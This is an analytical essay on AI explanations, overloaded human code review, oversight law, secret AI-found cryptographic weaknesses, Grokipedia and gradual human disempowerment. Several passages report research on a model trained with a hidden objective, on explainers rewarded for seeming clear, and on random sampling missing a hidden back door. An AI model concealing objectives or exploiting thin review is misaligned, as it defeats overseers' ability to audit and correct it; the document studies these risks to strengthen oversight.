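How much it matters that an explanation matches the way the system works depends on what the reader wants to learn. A reader who wants to know why a theorem is true can learn that from a correct explanation, even if the system found the theorem another way. But to predict when the system will make a mistake, she needs to know how it really works. Suppose a doctor learns from an AI system that a certain rash points to a rare disease. If that is true, it is useful to her even if the system relied on which hospital had sent the photograph, but she will be wrong about which of the system's diagnoses to trust.

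### A translation layer for science

*The Legibility Problem* (Carter, 2026) is about the output of AI systems rather than their inner workings. Carter fears that AI scientists will express their findings in forms suited to other AI systems, using concepts that don't correspond to human ones. Discoveries might then be buried in output that no laboratory or regulator can use. Chess players already rely on programs whose moves they can't fully explain, but the rules of chess stay fixed, while a scientific revolution can change the concepts that scientists use. Such revolutions used to take generations, and Carter thinks AI could bring one about in months.

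He doesn't want to slow the research down. He proposes new archives where scientists could question AI-generated findings, and AI systems that would explain discoveries rather than make them. Together these would form a "translation layer" between human and AI science. He also wants researchers to study how communities of AI scientists develop, so that people can see where the AI scientists' ideas are diverging from human ones.

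Millions of people have taken metformin, a diabetes drug, although nobody fully understands how it works. Carter uses this example himself, and it shows that his claim that people can't deploy discoveries they can't interpret is too strong. His proposal makes more sense for findings that, unlike a drug, are hard to test. The recent work on the Riemann proof is an early example of what he proposes, since AI systems drafted much of the explanation under human direction.

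The psychologist Molly Crockett and the anthropologist Lisa Messeri give a reason to be careful with such translators. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), they warned that AI tools can lead scientists to believe they understand more than they do. People are prone to this even without AI. In experiments published in 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices worked.

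Messeri and Crockett also describe two less obvious illusions. Scientists may think they are considering every plausible hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI tools can test, and they may treat a tool as neutral although it reflects its makers' choices and the data they used. A translation system could encourage both illusions. It might turn an unfamiliar concept into the nearest familiar one, and readers would have no way of knowing what they had missed.

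Training could make this worse. If developers reward a translator whenever scientists say an explanation was clear, it will learn to make explanations feel clear, just as the system in the vault learned to report what a person would see. Messeri and Crockett's warning shows that readers' satisfaction is poor evidence that they have understood. It doesn't show that people should do without AI explanations, since textbooks and lecturers can produce the same feeling of clarity.

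### Testing an explanation

Teachers have a better test, which is to give students a problem they haven't seen. The AlphaZero study did this with its final set of positions. A stronger version would give one group the explanation and another group the same amount of practice without it, then compare how well they did on new cases. The new cases should include some where the idea doesn't apply, because a person who understands a method also knows when not to use it.

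In subjects where such an exam is hard to write, an audience can test someone's understanding by asking questions. Tao's rule about expert-level talks relies on this. Weinreich proposes that anyone who can show they understand a paper as well as an author would should be able to claim co-ownership of it. He admits that this would be slow, since explaining a whole paper to a properly sceptical audience can take as long as a graduate course.

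These tests show whether people have understood the result, but not whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes how the system actually reached its answer. To test that, researchers have to change something the explanation cites and see whether the answer changes. If an AI system says it diagnosed pneumonia because of a shadow on the left lung, they can edit the shadow out of the scan. If the diagnosis stays the same, the explanation was probably false or incomplete. But the diagnosis may also change just because the edited scan looks unnatural, so researchers should also remove an irrelevant detail and check that this has less effect.

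Researchers can also test the method that produces the explanations. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led a network to its answer. When the researchers replaced everything the network had learned with random numbers, some of the methods still highlighted almost the same parts. Those highlights had looked convincing because they followed the outlines of objects, but they revealed very little about the network.

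Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the test that comes closest to the problem of the vault in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but couldn't examine its network or training data, failed. This is good evidence that outsiders need to do more than talk to a system to audit it. It is weaker evidence about how often they would succeed in practice, because the planted objective was one that people could describe in a sentence, and a real system might have learned something that nobody would think to look for.

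## What happens to human review when there is too much to read?

The teams that searched for a hidden objective had a single model to examine, but people who supervise AI systems at work usually have more output than they can read, even though they could understand most of it. They miss even the easy mistakes in files they never open. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) that this volume could overwhelm human oversight long before AI systems produce work that experts can't follow.

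### Code that nobody reads

Programmers have long reviewed one another's changes before adding them to a product. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, thinks this worked, without anyone planning for it, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. An AI agent can now write a thousand lines in less time than a person takes to read a paragraph.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer there was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity rather than quality. It also says that human review has become a bottleneck. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August,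 AI agents in its research organization were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a person worked.

Other companies report the same difficulty. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers, 45 percent of whom named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The survey's sponsor sells an AI review tool, so it had an interest in these results. But *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) cites a study by two Harvard economists, covering 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, as further evidence that programmers produce code faster than they can read it.

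Some people who build AI systems say they have lost track of their own work. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". These remarks may not be typical. OpenAI found that people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But a person can step in because a result looks wrong, without reading the code behind it.

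### Fewer comments per line

Bodkin and colleagues searched public records for signs that reviewers were paying less attention. They studied 2,135 open-source projects from 224 organizations that develop AI, and compared the first three months of 2024, before AI coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. A change counted as reviewed if a person other than its author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks. They also counted the comments reviewers attached to particular lines. They excluded 42 accounts that had each added 300 or more changes in any one quarter.

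| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no trace of AI | June 2026, traces of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that a person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Average length of a reviewed change | 366 lines | 603 lines | 772 lines |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

The totals that the researchers published imply that reviewers wrote about a quarter fewer comments on each change, even though the changes became much longer. Overall, people wrote about twice as many comments a month as in early 2024, but on nearly five times as much code, so they were spreading their attention over far more material.

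A reviewer may also read a change carefully and have no comments, and the line counts include files generated by programs. Some AI tools leave no trace, so the "no trace" column probably includes some AI-written code. The figures are therefore only suggestive. The decline was about as large in the 332 projects that were active throughout, so new projects with laxer review are unlikely to have caused most of it.

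People reviewed about half of the changes from the 42 busiest accounts in early 2024 and a fifth in June 2026. Much of that drop came from projects that joined later. In projects active throughout, the share fell only from about half to 44 percent.

### Ten reviewers and 160,000 lines

Suppose a company's AI agents write 160,000 lines of code a day, and its ten reviewers can each read 200 lines an hour. If the reviewers do nothing but read for eight hours, each gets through 1,600 lines, and together they read 16,000, or a tenth of the total. The company would need a hundred reviewers to read everything, and two hundred if the agents doubled their output.

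The reviewers could instead read a random sample. Suppose 5 percent of the agents' contributions have a password written into the code, where a thief could find it. The chance that a sample of 60 contributions includes no such password is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 5 percent, so the reviewers have about a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one. If each contribution is 600 lines long, they can read all 60 in just over two days.

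Rarer faults are much more likely to escape. The table shows the same sample of 60, taken from 10,000 contributions.

| Contributions with the fault | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 95% |
| 100 (1%) | 45% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 6% |
| 1 (0.01%) | 0.6% |

The reviewers would have to read 9,500 of 10,000 contributions, which would take about a year, to have a 95 percent chance of including the single faulty one. By reading a small sample, they can find out whether the agents are generally careless, but they will probably miss a single dangerous mistake or a single contribution in which somebody has hidden a back door to the company's software.

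These figures also assume that a reviewer always recognizes a fault when she reads it. If she notices the passwords only seven times in ten, the chance of catching one in the sample drops from 95 percent to 88 percent.

### How automation changes the reviewer

People often miss a machine's mistakes even when they look directly at them. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the right grade 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 percent to 20 percent. Accepting a machine's output without adequate checking is called automation bias, and the experiment suggests that experience reduces it but does not eliminate it.

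Supervising AI agents seems to encourage the same habit. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes people who approve so many of an agent's requests that they stop paying attention to them. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues warn that careless approvals could also affect later models, since developers use people's reactions as training data.

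The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in "Ironies of Automation" in 1983. Engineers automate a job partly because they consider people unreliable, but they still expect a person to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching a system that nearly always works. When it does fail, the operator is out of practice and may never have seen that kind of failure before.

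Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found a possible case of this loss of skill at four Polish clinics, where doctors had begun using AI to spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Before they had AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4 percent of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found growths in 22.4 percent. The researchers compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

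There is stronger evidence that AI can stop people from learning a new skill. In 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers, most of them junior, complete tasks with a software library they didn't know. They chose at random who could use an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without it. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Programmers with the assistant finished about two minutes faster, but that difference could be due to chance. Those who asked it for explanations did better on the quiz than those who let it do the work, although they may have been keener to learn. The experiment covered one short session, so it doesn't show what happens over a career.

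AI can also make supervision easier. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. AI agents could narrow this gap by taking over routine work, which would give researchers more time to check results. The agents also keep detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which few employees would accept. But the company may use the researchers' extra time for more research instead, which would create more work to check.

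### Referees and patent examiners

Scientific journals and conferences can't easily buy more of reviewers' time, because most reviewers are unpaid volunteers. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites an analysis of more than two million preprints, in which researchers who began using language models increased their output by 24 to 89 percent, depending on field and background. In 2025 the computer science section of arXiv, the main site for such preprints, stopped taking review articles and opinion papers that had not already passed peer review. In 2026 arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month.

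Reviewers have also turned to AI. Naito cites an estimate that 21 percent of the reviews for the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, were entirely AI-generated. The estimate comes from Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and ran it on about 75,800 reviews in November 2025. Pangram benefits from finding AI text, and its software can't show whether a reviewer read the paper before asking an AI system to write up her opinion. Even so, an editor who asks three people for independent reviews may now receive two that came from the same model.

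Other evidence suggests that some checks have become superficial. About one in twenty papers accepted at two major computer science conferences in 2025 cited at least two works that probably don't exist, according to a count that Naito reports. A reader can catch such a citation in a minute by searching for the cited title, without understanding the paper.

When patent examiners are promoted, they get fewer hours to review each application. Research that Naito cites found that they then search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, and that those patents are less likely to be valid. Patent offices' workloads are also growing. In December 2025 the Japanese office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, an increase the trade press linked to AI-assisted drafting.

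### What European law asks of a supervisor

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide court cases or university admissions. Under Article 14, companies must design these systems so that people can understand their abilities and limits, notice when something is wrong, and interpret the output correctly. The people overseeing a system must also be able to overrule or stop it, and must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

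These duties were due to start in August 2026. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) report in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU has delayed them until 2 December 2027 for some systems and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Many AI agents may never be subject to Article 14, because the Act classifies a system mainly by its intended use. An agent that writes a company's software, for example, may not count as high-risk.

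Scholars doubt that requiring a supervisor ensures real supervision. Mitchell and colleagues note that such rules list what supervisors must be able to do but include little about whether anyone could do it for every decision. Suppose a university employee has to approve 400 AI assessments of applicants in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. Even with a stop button, the authority to overrule the system and training in automation bias, she wouldn't have time to read the applications.

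A reviewer who approves a bad decision may also take the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. Ben Green, who studied 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, concluded in 2022 that people generally can't do what these policies ask. He thought the policies could therefore make flawed systems look legitimate.

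The doubts are reasonable, but Article 14 does require effective oversight. A regulator could take this to include enough time for each case, and could ask how often supervisors overrule the system and whether they catch errors that testers have planted. Without a test like this, an organization could comply by hiring someone to approve the system's outputs without checking them.

### Examining the people instead of the code

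Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test whether anyone understands the work. Independent experts choose a piece of research or software at an AI company and spend about ninety minutes questioning the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The staff get little notice and may not use AI to answer. Between them, they must be able to explain the design, how the code behaves, and why they made the main decisions, and they should be familiar with the results. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody can.

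In the paper's invented example, a team has written a program that tests many versions of an AI model and passes the best one on to other teams. The team explains the design well. An auditor then asks what happens to a test that stops early, and the team leader says that the program leaves it out of the ranking. But a colleague looks at the code and finds that the program fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed tests. A version could therefore win without finishing its safety test, and nobody on the team knows whether this has happened. The team fails even though a person had reviewed every change.

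After a failure, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work until the team understands it. If a department fails repeatedly, it loses the authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected versions. Individuals aren't punished, because the threat of punishment would encourage them to hide what they don't know. Some earlier research suggests that people check a machine's output more carefully when they feel accountable for the result, so the prospect of an audit might help even teams that the auditors never visit.

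If a tenth of the work would fail an audit, a first trial would need 22 audits to have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one failure. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that this would take auditors about 1,000 hours and staff 150 hours, not counting the auditors' training. That is little time for a large AI company. But nobody has tried such a trial, and auditors who depend on the company for income might be lenient, as Enron's were. A random sample would also probably miss a single team that had completely lost its understanding of the work.

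In a related proposal, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that oversight becomes empty when supervisors' understanding falls below a minimum level, and that organizations should regularly test whether supervisors can meet that level without AI assistance. The principle is sensible, but the minimum is hard to set. A supervisor may understand a payment system well enough to notice a missing transaction but not a security hole.

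### Slowing the flow and sorting the pile

Naito would limit how much material reaches the reviewers. If V is the number of items that arrive, L the time needed to review each one, and C the total time that reviewers have, they can do the job properly only if

V × L ≤ C.

Suppose a patent office has twice as much capacity as it needs, and its workload grows by 30 percent a year. The workload will exceed capacity after ln 2 / ln 1.3 years, or about 2.6. Each time the office doubles its staff, it gains only another 2.6 years. If it instead halves the growth rate to 15 percent, it has about five years from the start, and if it stops the growth, it never runs out of capacity.

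Naito proposes to estimate the work of reviewing each submission from things a computer can count, such as pages, claims and references, and to cap the total work the office accepts. Applicants over the cap might have to wait. The system would not judge the quality of a submission, because an AI judge would make mistakes and a human judge would use up the time the cap is meant to save, so a brilliant long application could wait behind several trivial short ones. Wealthy applicants could also find it easier to bear the delay or pay to avoid it. Naito presents the scheme as a way to gain time. In his own simulation, which uses assumed figures, it typically gains three years compared with improving supervision alone.

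A patent office can't tell the public to file fewer applications, but a software company can tell its own agents to write less code. It can also refuse to add code faster than its staff can review it.

Automated triage leaves the amount of material unchanged and uses AI to choose what people read. Osmani already uses AI agents to sort the changes people propose to his open-source projects. Suppose a program ranks 10,000 contributions by risk, with an 80 percent chance of putting the single dangerous one in the top 500. Reviewers who read those 500 would have the same chance of reaching it, compared with 5 percent if they read 500 at random.

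The ranking is useful only if the program can recognize danger, and AI checkers often miss the same problems as the systems they check. When Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on past failures of its claude.ai website, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. Engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the reviewer would have helped, but it would still have missed about two-thirds of them. Human reviewers should therefore read some of the contributions that the program ranked as safe, to find out how often it is wrong.

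### The price of understanding everything

The main objection to requiring understanding is that it would sacrifice much of AI's speed. In the example of the ten reviewers, the company would have to throw away nine-tenths of its agents' output or hire ninety more people. If the software helped a hospital schedule operations, patients would wait longer for its benefits. A company that accepted such a rule alone could also fall behind its competitors, which is one reason Bodkin and colleagues would like governments eventually to require audits.

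The rule would still preserve some of the speed. Suppose a new feature used to take four days to write and one day to review. If an AI agent writes it in a few minutes and a person still spends a day reviewing it, the team finishes nearly five times as fast as before. It gives up any further gain because the part of a job that hasn't become faster limits the speed of the whole, which engineers call Amdahl's law. For many companies, a fivefold speedup would still be a great improvement.

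Osmani used to advise programmers to read every line an AI system wrote. In *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026), he now argues that careful human reading is no longer the only way to review a change, or always the best, though every change still needs some review and a person who is responsible for the decision to release it. This is sensible for most of a shopping website, where customers will report a broken button within minutes and an engineer can restore the previous version.

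It is riskier for the code that trains the next AI model. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a flaw in that code can end up in the model itself, where people may not detect it, and that removing it may require retraining the model. The same caution applies to code that controls an AI agent's permissions or monitors the agent. If such code made up no more than a tenth of the company's output, the ten reviewers could read all of it. But somebody would have to decide which changes belong in that tenth, and a manager facing a release deadline has a strong reason to leave some out.

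## Who decides what happens to the knowledge AI systems produce?

A manager who decides which code gets a careful reading is deciding what people will know about it. Similarly, when an AI system discovers something, someone has to choose whether to publish it, whom to tell first and what to do about it, even if the result is certainly correct. In December 2026, two AI companies and several governments faced these choices over weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet.

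### Two companies and a secret

When someone logs in to their bank, encryption scrambles the messages so that an eavesdropper can't read them. The encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly on today's computers, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. A big enough quantum computer could solve some of them, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published post-quantum standards based on different problems. Organizations are already switching to these standards, though many expect the switch to take years.

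On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some current cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics rather than in anyone's software, so affected organizations will probably have to replace the algorithms. The companies said the post-quantum standards are unaffected and the public faces no immediate threat. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

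The two companies did not say which algorithms are weak, how the attacks work or exactly when they found them. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and begun adding safeguards to stop the models helping people develop new attacks. Both also brought forward the upgrade of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

By then the public had heard a week of confusing warnings. On 30 November Anthropic had published a different result, a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new standards. Knodel (2026) recounts in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that the company had shown it privately to several cryptographers. A new panel of experts, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack would need more computation than known attacks.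 But news of the panel's existence had fed rumours of a catastrophe.

Two days later, the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects the US government's own communications, issued a statement with two other agencies. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use, but that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on the same day, in a separate advisory, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their upgrades. Upgrades do not protect messages that have already been copied, and the advisory, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), also warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later.

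Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed part of the story on 3 December. He told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. He wouldn't name the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

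It is less clear whether anyone tried to stop the research. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to VandeHei, the Trump administration asked them to pause this work, partly for fear that China would steal it, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Barrett (2026) writes in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that on 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause.

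### Who had to understand the mathematics?

The case involved several decisions, and only some of them required anyone to follow the mathematics.

| Decision | Technical understanding | Authority | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the weaknesses real? | A great deal | None | Researchers at the companies, with British officials later agreeing |
| How soon could someone exploit them? | A great deal, plus intelligence about rivals | None | US agencies, in consultation with the companies |
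| What should the public learn? | Some | Control of the findings | The companies and the US government |
| When should an organization switch? | Little, given answers to the first two questions | Control of its systems | Each organization, on official advice |
| Should the research pause? | Some | Influence over the companies | Disputed |

The fourth decision shows that people who agree on the facts can still choose differently. The companies gave themselves until mid-2027. Britain kept its timetable, under which organizations should upgrade their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. A hospital with twenty-year-old equipment can't replace it as quickly as an AI company can update its servers, and a botched upgrade could shut down the hospital's systems. Someone has to weigh that risk against the risk of an attack, and a cryptographer has no special authority to do so.

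Outsiders could not check the answers to the first two questions, but they can check some AI results. In July, Anthropic published a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a lesser one on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. A modest speedup like the AES result is harder to confirm, because even with a Lean proof, an expert often has to check the statement it proves.

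The December findings are even harder to check, because the details are secret. If the companies could break a cipher in practice, they could prove it without revealing their method, by decrypting a message that a sceptic had chosen. This would work much like the colour-blind woman's test of the two balls. But they could not demonstrate a weakness this way if exploiting it would take an enormous amount of computing power.

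Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, objects that the people who could explain the findings were keeping quiet. As he understands it, they are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access if they speak. NIST's one statement named no algorithms, and the confidence it expressed seemed to concern only Anthropic's published work. Others offered hints and guesses. The chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had attended a briefing, advised people to assume that the two main kinds of encryption on the web were affected. The security expert Bruce Schneier reported hearing that a particular algorithm was "broken", a word that cryptographers use even for attacks nobody could carry out.

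Secrecy may still have been right, because publishing the attacks before banks could upgrade might have helped criminals more than it helped the banks. But the silence also did harm. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay report in *The world is not ending* (2026) that the price of Bitcoin plunged and that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and kept quiet to exploit them. He has no evidence that it did, and says that only people with access to classified information could know. The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose security flaws it finds, but he thinks it favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover mathematical attacks.

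### Would slowing the research help?

Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that caution about publishing a discovery is different from slowing discovery itself. She is an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. She welcomes coordination between AI companies and security agencies, and accepts that people need time to fix a system before anyone reveals how to attack it. But she thinks people can trust cryptography only because others have spent decades trying to break it. She argues that a pause would leave defenders ignorant without stopping their adversaries, because nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

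Goldwasser's article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI, which quoted her argument in their statement, also have an interest in continuing their research. These interests don't make her wrong, and the two companies made their discoveries separately, which supports her claim that others will find the same things.

One historical case partly supports her argument. In 1974, IBM researchers designing a cipher that became a US standard discovered a powerful method of attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened the cipher against it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the method secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it and published it around 1990, about sixteen years later. With AI, rediscovery would probably take much less time today.

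A pause could also help against theft, which Goldwasser's argument doesn't cover. Suppose a company knows that a cipher is weak and is deciding whether to spend a year turning the weakness into a working attack. A rival government might rediscover the weakness either way, but it can't steal an attack that nobody has built. Her argument therefore seems stronger for finding weaknesses than for developing attacks. The two are hard to separate, though, because defenders need to know how much an attack would cost before deciding how quickly to upgrade.

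### Who gets to use the model?

After OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026, mathematicians objected that they could not use the model that had found them, and they demanded equal access. Few people wanted the company to keep its theorems secret.

The demand is partly about fairness. A doctoral student may spend three years on a problem that a company's private model solves in an afternoon. If she had the same model, she could work on the next problem instead of waiting to see what the company released. The demand is also about who chooses the problems. OpenAI chose the ones it gave its model, and so influenced which parts of mathematics would advance that month. A company is likely to prefer problems that are famous or make good tests, and these may not be the ones mathematicians would find most useful to solve.

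The argument for publishing at once is that if OpenAI had held its results back for a year, mathematicians would have wasted time on problems it had already solved. Publication also let outsiders look for errors. A slower release would have given people more time to digest each result, but readers can set their own pace once the papers are public.

Publishing results and sharing the means of producing them are separate decisions, and other sciences have handled both. In 1996 the leaders of the Human Genome Project agreed to release DNA sequences publicly within about a day of assembling them. This gave every biologist the data but not the machines that produced it. Astronomers share the Hubble Space Telescope itself. Panels of scientists divide up its time by comparing proposals without seeing the applicants' names, and the winners usually have exclusive use of their data for only a few months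 before it becomes public. An AI company could let a similar panel allocate some of its model's time to mathematicians. The panel would need to know which problems are worth solving, but it could choose them without understanding how the model solves them.

### An encyclopedia with one editor

Whoever organizes knowledge influences what people believe, even if every statement is true. An encyclopedia article on a politician might devote ten paragraphs to her reforms and one to a bribery trial, or the reverse. A reader who doesn't know the subject can't tell what the editor left out.

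In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia of about 885,000 articles written by its AI model Grok. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) compared 72 of these articles with the matching Wikipedia articles and sorted the almost 60,000 sources cited across both sets into eight categories.

Wikipedia relied heavily on academic work, while Grokipedia cited less of it and drew more on user-generated material and civic organizations. The two encyclopedias' sourcing also varied between leisure topics, such as sport, and more sensitive ones, such as politics and conflict. The number of citations in Grokipedia rose in step with an article's length, but Wikipedia followed a different pattern. Human editors tend to add references where someone has challenged a claim, which may explain part of the difference.

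The study measured where the claims came from but didn't check whether they were true. A hobbyist's website can be right about a railway that no academic has studied. The sample was also tiny compared with either encyclopedia, and the study covered an early version of Grokipedia. Still, it shows that replacing the editors can change what counts as a good source without anyone announcing a new policy.

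The two encyclopedias also correct errors differently. Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, every earlier version remains public, and editors argue about changes on pages that anyone can read. Errors can still last for months, as in 2005, when an article falsely linked the journalist John Seigenthaler to the Kennedy assassinations for about four months. At first, Grokipedia's readers could only report errors. In late 2025 xAI began letting them suggest edits, but Grok decided whether to accept them, even when readers suggested them because they thought Grok was biased.

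Central control can make corrections faster, because one change to a model's instructions can improve every article it writes. It can also spread an error just as fast, whereas someone trying to slant as many Wikipedia articles would have to get past thousands of editors. In May 2025 the Grok chatbot began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions.

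AI summaries have a similar power, and readers seldom check the sources behind them. The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to Google pages with an AI summary, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source within the summary in only 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. Some of them probably had simpler questions that the summary answered, so the figures don't show that it misled anyone. But most readers will miss an error or omission in a summary if they never open the sources.

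### Good decisions that nobody can follow

*The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) asks whether government by algorithm can be legitimate, meaning that people have good reason to accept its authority. It builds on the philosopher David Estlund's argument against epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund accepted that some people may know better than others what a government should do, but argued that this doesn't give them the authority to rule, because others may reasonably refuse to accept them as rulers.

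Danaher thinks algorithms pose a similar threat. A public decision should have a good outcome, but the people it affects should also be able to take part in making it and understand the reasons for it. Suppose an AI system assigns children to schools and exam results improve everywhere, but no official can tell a mother why her son has to travel an hour each way. In Danaher's view, such a system loses legitimacy even if it chose the best school for the boy.

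Danaher considers two solutions. People could resist by keeping algorithms out of public decisions, but they would lose the better results algorithms produce. Or they could accommodate the algorithms, for instance by having people review the decisions or by improving human abilities enough to keep up. He doubts that either would work without giving up other things people value.

One reply is that citizens already accept rule by experts they can't follow. Since 1997 the Bank of England has set interest rates using economic models that very few voters could explain. The elected government sets the 2 percent inflation target, and the governor must write a public letter if inflation misses it by more than one percentage point. Parliament can change the law or take the power back. Voters don't need to understand the models, because they notice when prices rise and can elect a government that will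 change the arrangement.

This is a good reply to the claim that citizens must understand every decision, but only if they can contest decisions effectively. Economists outside the Bank can read its published reasoning and say where it went wrong. If nobody can follow an AI system's reasoning, critics have to rely on its results, which may be hard to judge in a single case. The mother can show that her son's journey is long, but not that another arrangement would have been better for everyone.

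A formal right to object is not enough without access to evidence. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post office branches, in cases that relied on figures from an accounting system called Horizon. The accused could defend themselves, but the law presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the accused had little access to the records that might have contained such evidence. In 2019, in a case brought by 555 branch operators, the High Court found that faults in Horizon could cause shortfalls in branch accounts.

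In 2020 a Dutch court stopped the use of SyRI, a system that flagged people for possible welfare fraud. The judges faulted the government for not disclosing how the system assessed risk. They did not have to understand the system themselves, because they could ask whether anyone affected was able to check it.

Danaher seems right about systems whose results people can't judge and whose owners control all the evidence. His argument is weaker where the aim is public, failures are easy to see, and voters or courts can remove the system without proving exactly what went wrong.

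### Losing control without a coup

The reply to Danaher assumes that people will keep the power to remove a system. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose this power without any AI system seizing control.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need them. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI systems do most of the work more cheaply, competition will push companies and governments to use them, and the people they replace will lose bargaining power. Changes in one area can then weaken people in others. For example, a company that no longer needs many workers may spend its profits on lobbying, and the resulting laws may make it easier to replace more people. Kulveit and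 colleagues fear that this loss of power could become permanent.

They compare this to states that live on oil. A government funded by oil instead of taxes on wages has less need to keep its citizens productive or content. Norway is an encouraging exception, since it has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth. But it was already a stable democracy when companies found the oil, which suggests that countries should strengthen their institutions before they come to depend on AI.

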